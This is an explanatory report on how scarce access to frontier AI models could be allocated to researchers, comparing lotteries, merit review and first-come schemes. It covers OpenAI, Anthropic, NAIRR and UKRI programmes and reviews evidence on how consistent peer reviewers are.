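# Lotteries or merit review: how to allocate scarce access to frontier AI models among researchers

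## What is scarce, and the rules for sharing it out

Researchers who want to study advanced AI models or use them in their work mostly depend on the companies that run them. Those companies and some governments give away some access as free credits, subscription seats, computing time, or early and deeper use of models that are unavailable to the public. When there are more requests than they can meet, someone has to choose among the applicants. Research funders have long made such choices by asking experts to rank applications. A growing number now use a lottery for part of the decision, and anyone allocating AI access could do the same.

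A lab with 100 places on a research programme and 1,000 qualified applicants can have experts pick the best 100, draw 100 names at random, accept the first 100 to apply, divide the budget into 1,000 small shares, charge a fee high enough that only 100 stay, or invite people it already knows. These rules favour different researchers and require different amounts of work from applicants. The choice is especially delicate in research on AI safety, the study of how models might cause harm and how to prevent it, because the lab is often choosing who will examine its own product.

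### What researchers receive

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps it on its own servers, and outsiders reach it through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send the model text and get an answer back. Developers charge for API use by the token, which is a word or part of one. API credits are prepaid API use. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, for example, describes credits of up to $1,000, valid for 12 months on any of the company's publicly available models.

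A compute grant gives researchers time on computing hardware, instead of money, so that they can train or run models themselves. Training a model can cost far more than studying one through an API. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) cites an estimate of about $4.6 million for training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020, and puts the API cost of one paper on that model's anti-Muslim bias at less than $100. It proposes that a planned US public computing resource let academics spend their compute budgets on models reached through an API.

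Structured access means letting outsiders use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the model itself. The term comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). By then, OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and offered its successor, GPT-3, through an API. Shevlane set two conditions. The developer must restrict how people use the system, and must also stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it. A model that anyone can download fails the second condition, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it.

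An ordinary commercial API gives structured access to anyone who pays. Anthropic tells scientists that they can open an account and call its Claude models immediately, without contacting the company. Applicants to its science programme compete for free credits, so there the company is rationing the subsidy.

### What a public interface leaves out

Some kinds of access that researchers need were not for sale in 2023. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers and coded 66 papers on AI safety by the access each had used. The sample leans towards industry because they started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models to which the researchers had internal access, compared with only one of the 18 academic papers. Ten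 of the other academic papers used open-source models, which anyone can download, five used an API and two used a mixture.

The needs varied with the kind of research. Sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the answers, was enough for much of the work that measures how models behave, though a doctoral student complained that repeating runs often enough to get statistically significant results became expensive without free credits. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, mattered more to people trying to make models safer, and none of the 19 papers in that category had used an API. One interviewee wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and could not begin without permission to fine-tune. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model arrives at its output, needed to read and alter its internal states, the numbers it computes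 while producing an answer.

Researchers also wanted stable versions, so that others could repeat an experiment after a newer model came out, and they wanted to know what they were testing. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human ratings, and learned after publication that the model had never had such training. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said access could decide which projects went ahead.

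Bucknall and Trager recommended a separate research API offering fine-tuning, stable versions, fuller information and the probabilities from which a model picks each word. They excluded internal states as too sensitive. Researchers who were trusted more would get deeper access, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide case by case. They acknowledged that such a scheme would need criteria for each level and a fair way of applying them, but supplied neither. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) likewise left open how a wide range of researchers and institutions could get equitable access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) called for subsidised API use, stable versions and an independently mediated access programme.

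Part of the gap has since narrowed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that some outside evaluators now see a model's written reasoning and get longer to test it. Many can still only send prompts and read the answers, often for days when they need weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

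### Why access runs short

The most obvious cause of scarcity is limited money and computing capacity. Each free answer uses hardware that could serve a paying customer, and Bucknall and Trager expected this cost to deter developers who saw no return from outside research. A larger budget eases this kind of shortage. OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* announced a programme that starts with 10,000 people and is planned to reach 100,000 through 2027.

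Staff time is harder to expand. Someone at the company has to negotiate terms, set up safeguards and answer the researchers' questions. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few people with the right experience, or none with time to spare. They suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison officer, which would make staff time go further, but it would still be limited.

Developers deliberately keep access scarce to reduce the risk of misuse. Serving one more user would cost them little, but that user might use the model to cause harm or leak what they learn. Evaluators sometimes receive a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use it to prepare a cyberattack.

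A lottery adds no places, but it can decide who gets the existing ones when money, hardware or staff are short. It does nothing to prevent misuse, because a draw is as likely to pick a dangerous applicant as a harmless one. If ten of the 1,000 applicants meant harm, a draw of 100 would admit at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time. The company therefore has to vet applicants, checking their identity, affiliation and purpose, before any draw. Safeguards take staff time, so more people could easily pass the vetting than the company can supervise, and a lottery may still be useful for choosing among them.

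Labs can also split some of what they give away, so that nobody has to be turned down. A lab with $1 million in credits can make 100 awards of $10,000 or 1,000 of $1,000. A place on a supervised programme is harder to split, because an hour a week of a mentor's attention shared among ten people is only six minutes each. Dividing access into short periods also makes it less useful. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find the obvious weaknesses but lack time to design new tests. Even credits can be split too far, since an experiment that needs 50,000 runs gains little from a budget for 5,000.

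### The allocation rules

Merit review is selection by expert judgement of the proposal, the applicant or both. It is called peer review when the experts are fellow researchers. Typically several reviewers score each application, the organiser combines the scores into a ranking, and awards go from the top down until they run out. The funding line is the point in the ranking where the awards run out, which in the lab's case is just below the hundredth name.

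A full lottery draws at random from all applicants who meet basic eligibility criteria, without judging quality. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from a coalition for reforming research assessment, includes this form. Each of the lab's 1,000 applicants would have a one in ten chance.

Most lotteries in research funding are partial, meaning that the organiser draws only among applications that reviewers have first sorted or passed. A threshold lottery gives every application above a minimum standard the same chance, however strong it is. If reviewers found 400 of the 1,000 good enough, each would have one chance in four. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) found in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that threshold lotteries are the most common design in use. They name the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders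 that have adopted it.

A tie-break lottery uses chance only for applications too close to the funding line to rank reliably. The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range for the quality of each proposal. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and draws lots among the rest. If 70 of the lab's applicants were clearly above the line and 90 straddled it, those 90 would draw lots for the remaining 30 places, each with a one-in-three chance.

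When everyone in a group has an equal chance of selection, a small change in score near the group's edge can sharply change an applicant's chance. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing lottery designs on review data from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences. They found that changing a single review by one point could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose chances that rise steadily with the score. In one example, four candidates for two awards have chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

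Reviewers in all these partial lotteries still have to read every eligible application. A pre-application lottery spares them most of that work by drawing who may submit a full proposal before any review takes place. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes a German fund for university teaching that received 5,792 eligible expressions of interest in 2024, each at most 1,500 characters long. The fund drew 500 of them, invited full proposals from the winners and, after peer review, paid for 152 projects.

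First come, first served gives places to the earliest applicants until none are left. It needs no judges, and it rewards people who hear about the places early and can write fast. The same German fund had used a queue in 2022, when it sent only the first 600 proposals to reviewers, so a queue, like a lottery, can also limit the number of proposals to review.

Equal division gives every eligible applicant the same share, which for the lab means a tenth of a full award each. Pricing gives access to those willing and able to pay, so the lab would raise its fee until only 100 applicants remained. Commercial APIs already allocate access by price, even when they give academics a discount.

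Under sponsor choice, the company that owns the model picks the researchers, using criteria it need not publish. It may consult experts but does not have to follow their advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that third-party access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion, so sponsor choice is the default wherever a lab has not committed to another rule.

### Standards for comparing them

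Research value is the worth of the results that access makes possible. Review scores help identify it only to the extent that they have predictive validity, meaning that they predict how the work will turn out. Giving a place to someone who would otherwise have bought the same access adds less value than giving it to an equally good project that could not have happened without it, so the strongest application may not be the best use of a place.

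Allocation takes up the time of applicants, including those whose proposals fail, and of reviewers and administrators. It also delays the research. A Volkswagen Foundation scheme for risky research took three to five months over each selection, according to *The experimental research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues. A grant of money keeps most of its usefulness after such a wait, but access to a particular model may not if the developer has replaced it by then.

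People disagree about whether partial lotteries are fair in substance. Bendiscioli and colleagues report that supporters in the literature say equal chances for all deserving applications remove bias, while critics say recognition in science should follow merit. CoARA adds that no draw can help people who never applied.

Independence from the sponsor matters most when the research concerns the sponsor's own model. A rule protects independence if researchers can publish unwelcome findings without fear of losing access, and if the company can't keep likely critics out from the start. A rule is secure to the extent that it keeps dangerous capabilities and confidential information from people who would misuse them. The two standards can conflict because the developer's own vetting, however necessary, also gives it a chance to exclude critics.

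The last standard is how much the organiser can learn from the result. When experts choose the best applicants, the losers were probably weaker to begin with, so a later difference between the two groups is weak evidence of what access achieved. After a random draw, winners and losers differ at the outset only by chance, so a later difference larger than chance would explain is evidence that access had an effect. Bendiscioli and colleagues stress that trying something new counts as an experiment only if the organiser has arranged to learn from it. The lab would therefore need to follow the 900 who lost as well as the 100 who won.

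## How labs and governments allocate access now

OpenAI and Anthropic allocate free access by merit review, on a first-come, first-served basis, or by eligibility rules combined with their own discretion. None of their programmes described below includes a lottery in its terms. The UK government does use a lottery, but for time on its supercomputers rather than access to a company's models.

Most of the available evidence on how these programmes select applicants comes from their published terms. These terms are clearer about who may apply than about how staff choose among eligible applicants.

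### Free credits

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers credits of up to $1,000 for research on the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society. Applicants need an active affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, in a country where OpenAI's API is available. OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply and says it especially wants to support people with limited money and institutional backing.

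Staff assess applications in March, June, September and December. OpenAI says they check whether the proposal is relevant, whether it fits the programme's priorities, and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. The first two checks amount to a light merit review, and the third guards against fraud. If 200 relevant proposals from genuine researchers arrived in a quarter with enough credits for 100, these checks would not determine which 100 should get them. Successful applicants receive credits about four to six weeks after the review ends, so anyone who applies just after a review waits at least four months. Researchers who use up their credits can't get a top-up, but they can apply again and describe their progress.

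Anthropic's AI for Science program offers up to $50,000 per project, 50 times OpenAI's limit. The program mostly supported biology at first, and Anthropic opened it to other sciences in 2026. The company's help page still lists an older limit of $20,000, to be spent within six months.

Anthropic's staff evaluate applications on the first Monday of each month. At the programme's launch, Anthropic said the reviewers would include subject experts. It names scientific merit, potential impact and technical feasibility as criteria, and screens every proposal for biosecurity risks. Under its rules of 25 August 2026, the highest-scoring eligible applications receive the credits, which makes this merit review with a funding line and no element of chance. The company promises an objective evaluation, but the rules let it choose winners "in its sole discretion" and make its decisions final.

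Any researcher may apply under the 2026 announcement, but Anthropic's definition of scientific merit includes the team's credentials and affiliation with a research institution. An independent researcher may therefore be eligible but lose points for having no institution.

Winners agree to take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may publish the aggregated findings. The rules contain no similar arrangement for rejected applicants.

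### Credits for safety research

Of the credit schemes now open, OpenAI's is the closest to a scheme for safety research. Its topics include alignment (whether a model pursues the goals people intend), interpretability, robustness and misuse. $1,000 in credits covers many short tests of a model's behaviour, but not much work that needs long or repeated runs.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, which can look like abuse to the company that runs it. Safety researchers therefore face a problem that a chemist with the same credits does not. Anthropic gives AI for Science participants no exemption from its usage policy, even for red-teaming, and takes action when an organisation's prompts break the rules too often. OpenAI also holds the researchers it supports to its usual policies and tells those who lose access by mistake to appeal. A grant may be worth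 less to a red-teamer than its dollar value.

Anthropic has also offered credits specifically for safety work. In 2024, according to its *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, alignment researchers could email the company their role, institution, links to past work and two or three sentences about their research plan. The company aimed to reply within a few business days. By 2025 it had an External Researcher Access Program, which it described as offering free credits for AI safety and alignment research but no access to unreleased models. Staff reviewed applications once a month, and Anthropic received "thousands of applications each month", according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* It is unclear whether the programme is still open.

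Larger sums come with a position at the company. Anthropic gives each of its safety research fellows close mentorship from its researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing, which is 15 times OpenAI's largest credit grant.

Public calls for access to unreleased models are rarer. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next frontier models, and applications closed on 10 January 2025. The company wanted new tests and controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. It did not state the number of places or the selection criteria. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a few testing partnerships, which are separate from its credit programme.

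### Subscription seats for scientists

Both companies also give scientists subscriptions, which suit people who use a model in their work better than those who need to run thousands of automated tests on one.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers in summer 2026 and plans to expand it from 10,000 places to 100,000. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, researchers at selected universities could apply at launch and, once approved, invite up to four collaborators. Each collaborator counted towards the total, so as few as 20,000 successful applicants, each inviting four colleagues, could fill the 100,000 places.

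The offer has since shrunk. From 23 November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* provides three seats for up to 12 months on Plus, one of ChatGPT's ordinary paid plans. One seat is for the applicant and two are for collaborators, who may now come from other academic institutions. Earlier awards keep their original terms. If collaborators still count toward the same 100,000 places, those places would go to at least 33,000 teams.

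Applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published within the past three years in one of seven fields: biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, or physics. A computer scientist working on AI safety can qualify, but a legal scholar working on AI regulation or a safety researcher at an independent nonprofit can't. By limiting the fields, OpenAI partly decides which scientific problems deserve attention, which it said at launch it did not want to do. OpenAI says that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval, and it does not explain how it chooses among eligible applicants.

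Anthropic allocates promotional seats first come, first served. Under its *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), the first 10,000 scientists who sign up and pass verification while the offer is open get the promotional price. Standard seats are free for 12 months, and premium seats, with five times the usage limits, cost $15 a month.

Only the head of a lab at an accredited university or nonprofit research institute can sign up and then add members, up to a total of 25 seats. Anthropic announced 10,000 seats, enough for 400 labs with 25 seats each. A doctoral student whose supervisor is slow to sign up or uninterested cannot get a seat.

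If a lab doesn't use its plan for 90 days in a row, Anthropic may end the free pricing and close the account. Most other programmes let unused access expire. Anthropic may also refuse or revoke the offer for anyone it judges ineligible. Biologists and chemists get its Opus-class models but not its strongest ones, because of the risk of misuse. The company intends to add places beyond the first 10,000.

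### The American national resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) lets researchers in the United States request computing time, models, data and software from government centres and companies. It started as a pilot in January 2024 and, according to GovExec (2026), was due to expire in January 2026. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced a permanent operations centre to replace the pilot. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the centre's award at $35 million over five years. The money pays for a national portal, training, user support and coordination among the providers.

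*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes the pilot's selection process. Researchers can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time. About once a month, two or more peer reviewers assess each proposal on its fit with the focus areas, the project's readiness and feasibility, the team's experience, the need for the resource and the amount requested. A committee then matches the selected projects to resources and may change the quantity or the provider. Applicants hear within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Applicants with smaller requests, for projects of up to three months, hear within two weeks.

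OpenAI and Anthropic were among the government programme's providers in September 2025. One sample request that Michael and Middelkoop show applicants is for $16,000 of OpenAI use over a year, 16 times the limit of OpenAI's own credit programme. So a researcher may get more access to a company's model by applying to the government than to the company.

The companies still help allocate access, since every provider has a representative on the matching committee. Researchers who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from outside partners, but those who want to use a company's model can't. Peer reviewers judge each proposal before it reaches the committee, which gives a critic of the company more protection than if the company's own staff did all the judging.

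According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, when a machine is full, the organisers move a good project to another one with room. This works for computing time because one set of chips can often replace another, but a study of how Claude behaves can't switch to another model without changing its subject. NAIRR provides only the resource, so it also expects applicants to have money for the research already.

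In 2024, ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, on a government laboratory's website, listed AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as a focus area. Michael and Middelkoop's 2025 list has interpretability, security and trust instead. Much safety research would fit under either wording.

The NAIRR pilot's first round in May 2024 supported 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). By September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects, and Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators over two and a half years, or roughly 30 a month. These figures count awards, so they don't show what share of applicants succeeded. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* refers to "tremendous demand" but gives no success rate. NAIRR publishes each successful project's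 leader, institution, title, abstract and resources, so outsiders can examine who won.

### British computing time, from panels to lotteries

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers time on national supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. It measures awards in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that most AI work uses. Researchers can train their own models or run ones they have downloaded, but the awards do not include access to GPT or Claude.

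Expert panels judged the early calls. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) was open from 30 June to 7 July and asked applicants 17 questions. An independent panel of AI researchers was to judge the answers rapidly. It looked for ambition, fit with the priority areas (fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security), and evidence that applicants had already done frontier AI research on GPUs and lacked computing power, not expertise. The one-week window and the requirement for past experience both favour established groups. A later call, the *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), allowed a month for applications, offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU hours, and also used an appointed panel.

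UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, opened its Innovator route in late 2025. The funding call, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, offered 2 million GPU hours in awards of 50,000 to 150,000, enough for 13 to 40 projects. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, a method known as distributed peer review, and a partial lottery settled some of the awards. UKRI expected applicants to have used a smaller AIRR award first. Those who had not would get a trial month before receiving the full allocation.

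UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025) has applicants review each other's proposals. To remove the incentive to mark down rivals, it splits applicants into two groups. Each group scores the other's proposals and competes only for its own share of the budget, so a harsh score can't improve the reviewer's own position. Each applicant reviews about five proposals, and UKRI disqualifies those who submit their reviews late. UKRI did not try to match proposals to reviewers' expertise. Reviewers may not use AI tools to write their comments.

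UKRI used the same approach in the *AI open access call*, which closed on 17 July 2026. It offered up to 8 million GPU hours, about two months of computing on the entire Bristol machine. Projects could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, so the total could cover 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Reviewers gave up to five stars for fit with the priority areas, ambition, past GPU use and attention to ethics. In *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, UKRI advised them to write at least 250 words. Applicants receive the comments unedited.

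Applications are sorted by score into three tiers, and those in the bottom tier receive no hours. Projects in the top tier receive hours first, and if there are too many for the available hours, UKRI draws lots among them. If hours remain, UKRI may draw from the middle tier until they run out.

Suppose there are 40 equal awards, with 30 applications in the top tier and 50 in the middle. All 30 top-tier applications win, and a lottery among the other 50 fills the remaining ten places, giving each a one-in-five chance. If the top tier had 60 applications, a lottery among them would fill all 40 places, and the middle tier would have no chance. The share of awards decided by lottery can therefore vary widely from round to round under the same rule.

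UKRI also uses a draw for small awards. The Gateway route gives 10,000 GPU hours, a little less than five GPUs provide in three months of continuous running. In November 2025, UKRI relied on a light review by staff. The current terms, in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, add three tiers and a partial lottery. Within the top tier, people who have never used AIRR have priority. Staff review the applications, UKRI makes awards every two weeks, and researchers get access about a month after applying.

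A researcher may submit any number of separate Gateway applications, and if a draw is held, each extra application in the tier being drawn from gives the researcher another chance of selection. A lab copying this scheme for API credits would probably want to limit each person or team to one entry.

Small companies can also apply through Rapid Access, which does not use a lottery. UKRI aims to check applications weekly and provide 20,000 GPU hours within two weeks.

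Gateway is the nearest precedent among these programmes for a lottery over API credits. Gateway awards and API credits are both small, come in standard sizes and need little supervision, and UKRI's schedule suggests that a lottery need not delay them much. Gateway is a poorer guide to allocating access to models that are restricted because they could be misused. Its topics include models that resist attack and can explain their decisions, so some safety research would qualify.

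### The programmes compared

| Programme | What it gives | Who may apply | Who decides | Basis for choosing | How often | Information on applicants and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | OpenAI | Relevance, fit, genuine applicant | Quarterly | No totals; applicants get an email after review |
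| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, from November 2026 | Three Plus seats for up to 12 months | Faculty and postdocs in seven fields | OpenAI | Eligibility, then unstated | In rounds | Planned number of places only |
| Anthropic: AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits a project | Researchers outside excluded countries | Anthropic, including subject experts | Highest scores, after biosecurity screening | Monthly | No totals; no individual reply to unsuccessful applicants |
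| Anthropic: Team plan for scientists | 1 to 25 seats a lab for 12 months, free or $15 a month each | Heads of academic and nonprofit labs | Anthropic | Verified eligibility, then order of sign-up | Continuous until the cap | Cap of 10,000 only |
| Anthropic: External Researcher Access Program, 2025 | API credits | AI safety and alignment researchers | Anthropic | Safety or alignment purpose; ranking unstated | Monthly | "Thousands" of applications a month; no number of awards |
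| Michael and Middelkoop: NAIRR pilot | Computing time, model use and tools for up to 12 months | US-based researchers and educators | Peer reviewers, then a committee with providers | Fit, readiness, feasibility, experience, need, amount | Monthly | Details of successful projects; nothing on refusals |
| *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* | Time on the Bristol supercomputer | University and public-sector groups in the UK | Independent panel | Priority area, ambition, past GPU use | Once, in 2025 | No totals |
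| UKRI: Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours for three months | UK researchers and companies | Staff | Staff review, then partial lottery; new users first | Every two weeks | No totals |
| *AI open access call* | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours for 6 or 12 months | UK researchers and organisations | Other applicants, then UKRI | Peer scores, then partial lottery | Once, in 2026 | No totals; reviewers' comments go to applicants |

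### What published rules leave unknown

None of these programmes publishes enough to calculate a success rate. NAIRR and AIRR come closest, because it is public roughly how many projects they have supported. A minister said that AIRR had supported more than 350 as of January 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Without the number of applications, though, readers cannot tell whether most applicants succeeded. The published figures for the German teaching fund, by contrast, imply that about one in 38 eligible entries succeeded.

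The terms also don't indicate how carefully anyone reads an application. Suppose the "thousands" that Anthropic received each month in 2025 were 2,000. Two people working full time could just about read them all at ten minutes each, but at an hour each it would take 12 or 13 people. Either would count as a monthly evaluation, though the second would allow a much closer reading.

Written criteria also leave much to the reviewer's judgment. Michael and Middelkoop tell NAIRR applicants to show their calculations and present the $16,000 request for OpenAI use as an excellent example. The request gives a monthly bill of $1,335, but at the prices it quotes, the bill should be $1,375. A sensible reviewer might well ignore such a trivial error, but a stricter one might not.

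The British terms do not make clear how much the lottery decides. UKRI does not state how many applications fall into each tier or how many awards depend on a draw, and officials make the final allocation. Publishing those numbers after each round would take little effort and would not identify any applicant. Most of these programmes depend on reviewers being able to tell a stronger application from a weaker one, but their terms contain no evidence on how often two reviewers would agree.

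## How reliably reviewers pick the best proposals

Research funders and machine-learning conferences have tested whether their reviewers agree about the same application and, in separate tests, whether review scores predict how the research turns out.

Agreement alone does not show that reviewers choose well. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that pick papers by counting their references, and so agree but choose badly. Reviewers who shared a prejudice would do the same. But if reviewers disagree so much that a proposal's score depends heavily on who happened to read it, the score can't closely predict anything that happens later.

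### Two committees, the same papers

The most direct test of agreement is to have two committees judge the same work without knowing of each other. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has done this twice. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the selection that year, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101, while they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee turned down about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random, at the same acceptance rates, would have agreed on about 11 acceptances.

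Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, repeated the experiment on 882 papers from the 2021 conference. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%), compared with the 35% expected from random choice. Reviewing was no less consistent than in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

Many of these splits were close calls. When the organisers showed senior reviewers the other committee's verdict, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had missed a wrong proof or an earlier paper with the same idea that the other had found. Researchers who had written several papers together also disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. More careful reviewing would catch more errors but would not settle disagreements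 about what makes research valuable.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same figure if both chose at random | Improvement on random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (highlighted papers only) | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
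| 22.7% (actual decisions) | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

The lab with 100 places and 1,000 applicants would accept 10%, which falls between the first two rows. If its reviewers were about as consistent as those at NeurIPS, a second panel would replace between 68 and 83 of the 100 winners. Rerunning a full lottery would replace about 90. The figure of 83 may be too pessimistic, because committees chose the highlighted papers partly for their appeal to a broad audience, which is a matter of taste.

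Relative to chance, the committees in the 2021 results recognised strong papers as reliably as weak ones, although reviewers are often said to be better at recognising weak work. A second committee would have rejected 50.6% of the accepted papers and accepted 14.9% of the rejected ones. Random choice would have given 77.3% and 22.7%, so both error rates were 35% lower than chance. The first rate is higher because far more papers were rejected than accepted. The same arithmetic may explain part of a result in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, where pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

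### Agreement on grant proposals

Grant reviewers judge plans instead of finished papers, so their work is closer to a lab's review of access requests. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder, which had paid for 620 of them. Panels of seven to 13 people had scored each proposal. Graves and colleagues simulated slightly different panels by drawing at random from the members' real scores, so that one member's score might count twice and another's not at all. They then checked which proposals would have scored above the funding line.

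Only 255 proposals, 9% of the total, won under every simulated panel. Another 788 won under some panels, and 1,662 never won. Of the 620 actual winners, 59% lost under at least one simulated panel. That figure counts a proposal that lost once the same as one that lost half the time, so it is not a typical winner's chance of losing. The simulation probably understates how much panels differ, because the members had discussed the proposals together before scoring them. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to disagree more.

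Most studies of grant review express agreement between reviewers as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from differences between reviewers of the same proposal. A reliability of 1 means that reviewers always give a proposal the same score, and 0 means that one reviewer's score does not help predict another's. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises reliability because their individual errors partly cancel out. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has reliability *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

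In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to score 25 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and estimated that the reliability of their scores was zero. Others have cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed why it does not support that conclusion. The NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers saw only strong ones. When proposals are similar in quality, the differences between them shrink while the differences between reviewers stay the same, so reliability falls towards zero. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept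 only the best-scoring two-thirds, or a smaller top share, the estimate dropped to zero. Some of that drop results from the method, because they selected the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured.

Both the zero and the 0.61 are relevant to the lab. Reviewers who see all 1,000 applications can probably agree on many of the poor ones. Once they have cut the list to 400 good ones, they may barely agree on which 100 are best.

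The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), points to somewhat lower agreement, based on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders used an average of three to five reviewers per application, whose combined reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take eight to 14 reviewers.

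If the Norwegian figures held for AI access, one staff member reading credit applications alone would have a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. The US NAIRR pilot guaranteed each proposal two reviewers, which would give a reliability of 0.31 to 0.45. UKRI assigns about five reviewers to each proposal for British supercomputer time, which would give 0.52 to 0.67.

Choosing different reviewers might not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that lasting differences between reviewers, such as a habit of marking harshly, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer reacted to it. Reviews by subject specialists showed about 15% more disagreement than other reviews, perhaps because specialists notice more things to argue about. A lab that brings in safety experts may therefore get better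 judgments, but probably not more uniform ones. More thorough reviews showed about 6% less disagreement.

Reviewers can also give similar scores without reliably distinguishing between proposals. The Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder, had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores but the lowest reliability, because most of its applications received similar marks. Clustered scores may also explain the high agreement reported in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants where scores were generally high.

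Discussion also does little to make the outcome less dependent on the choice of panel. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment in which several panels scored funded NIH applications before and after meeting. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly below the level expected by chance.

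### Do scores predict results?

Predictive validity is harder to measure because someone has to wait for the results and decide how to count them. Most studies count how many later papers cite the work.

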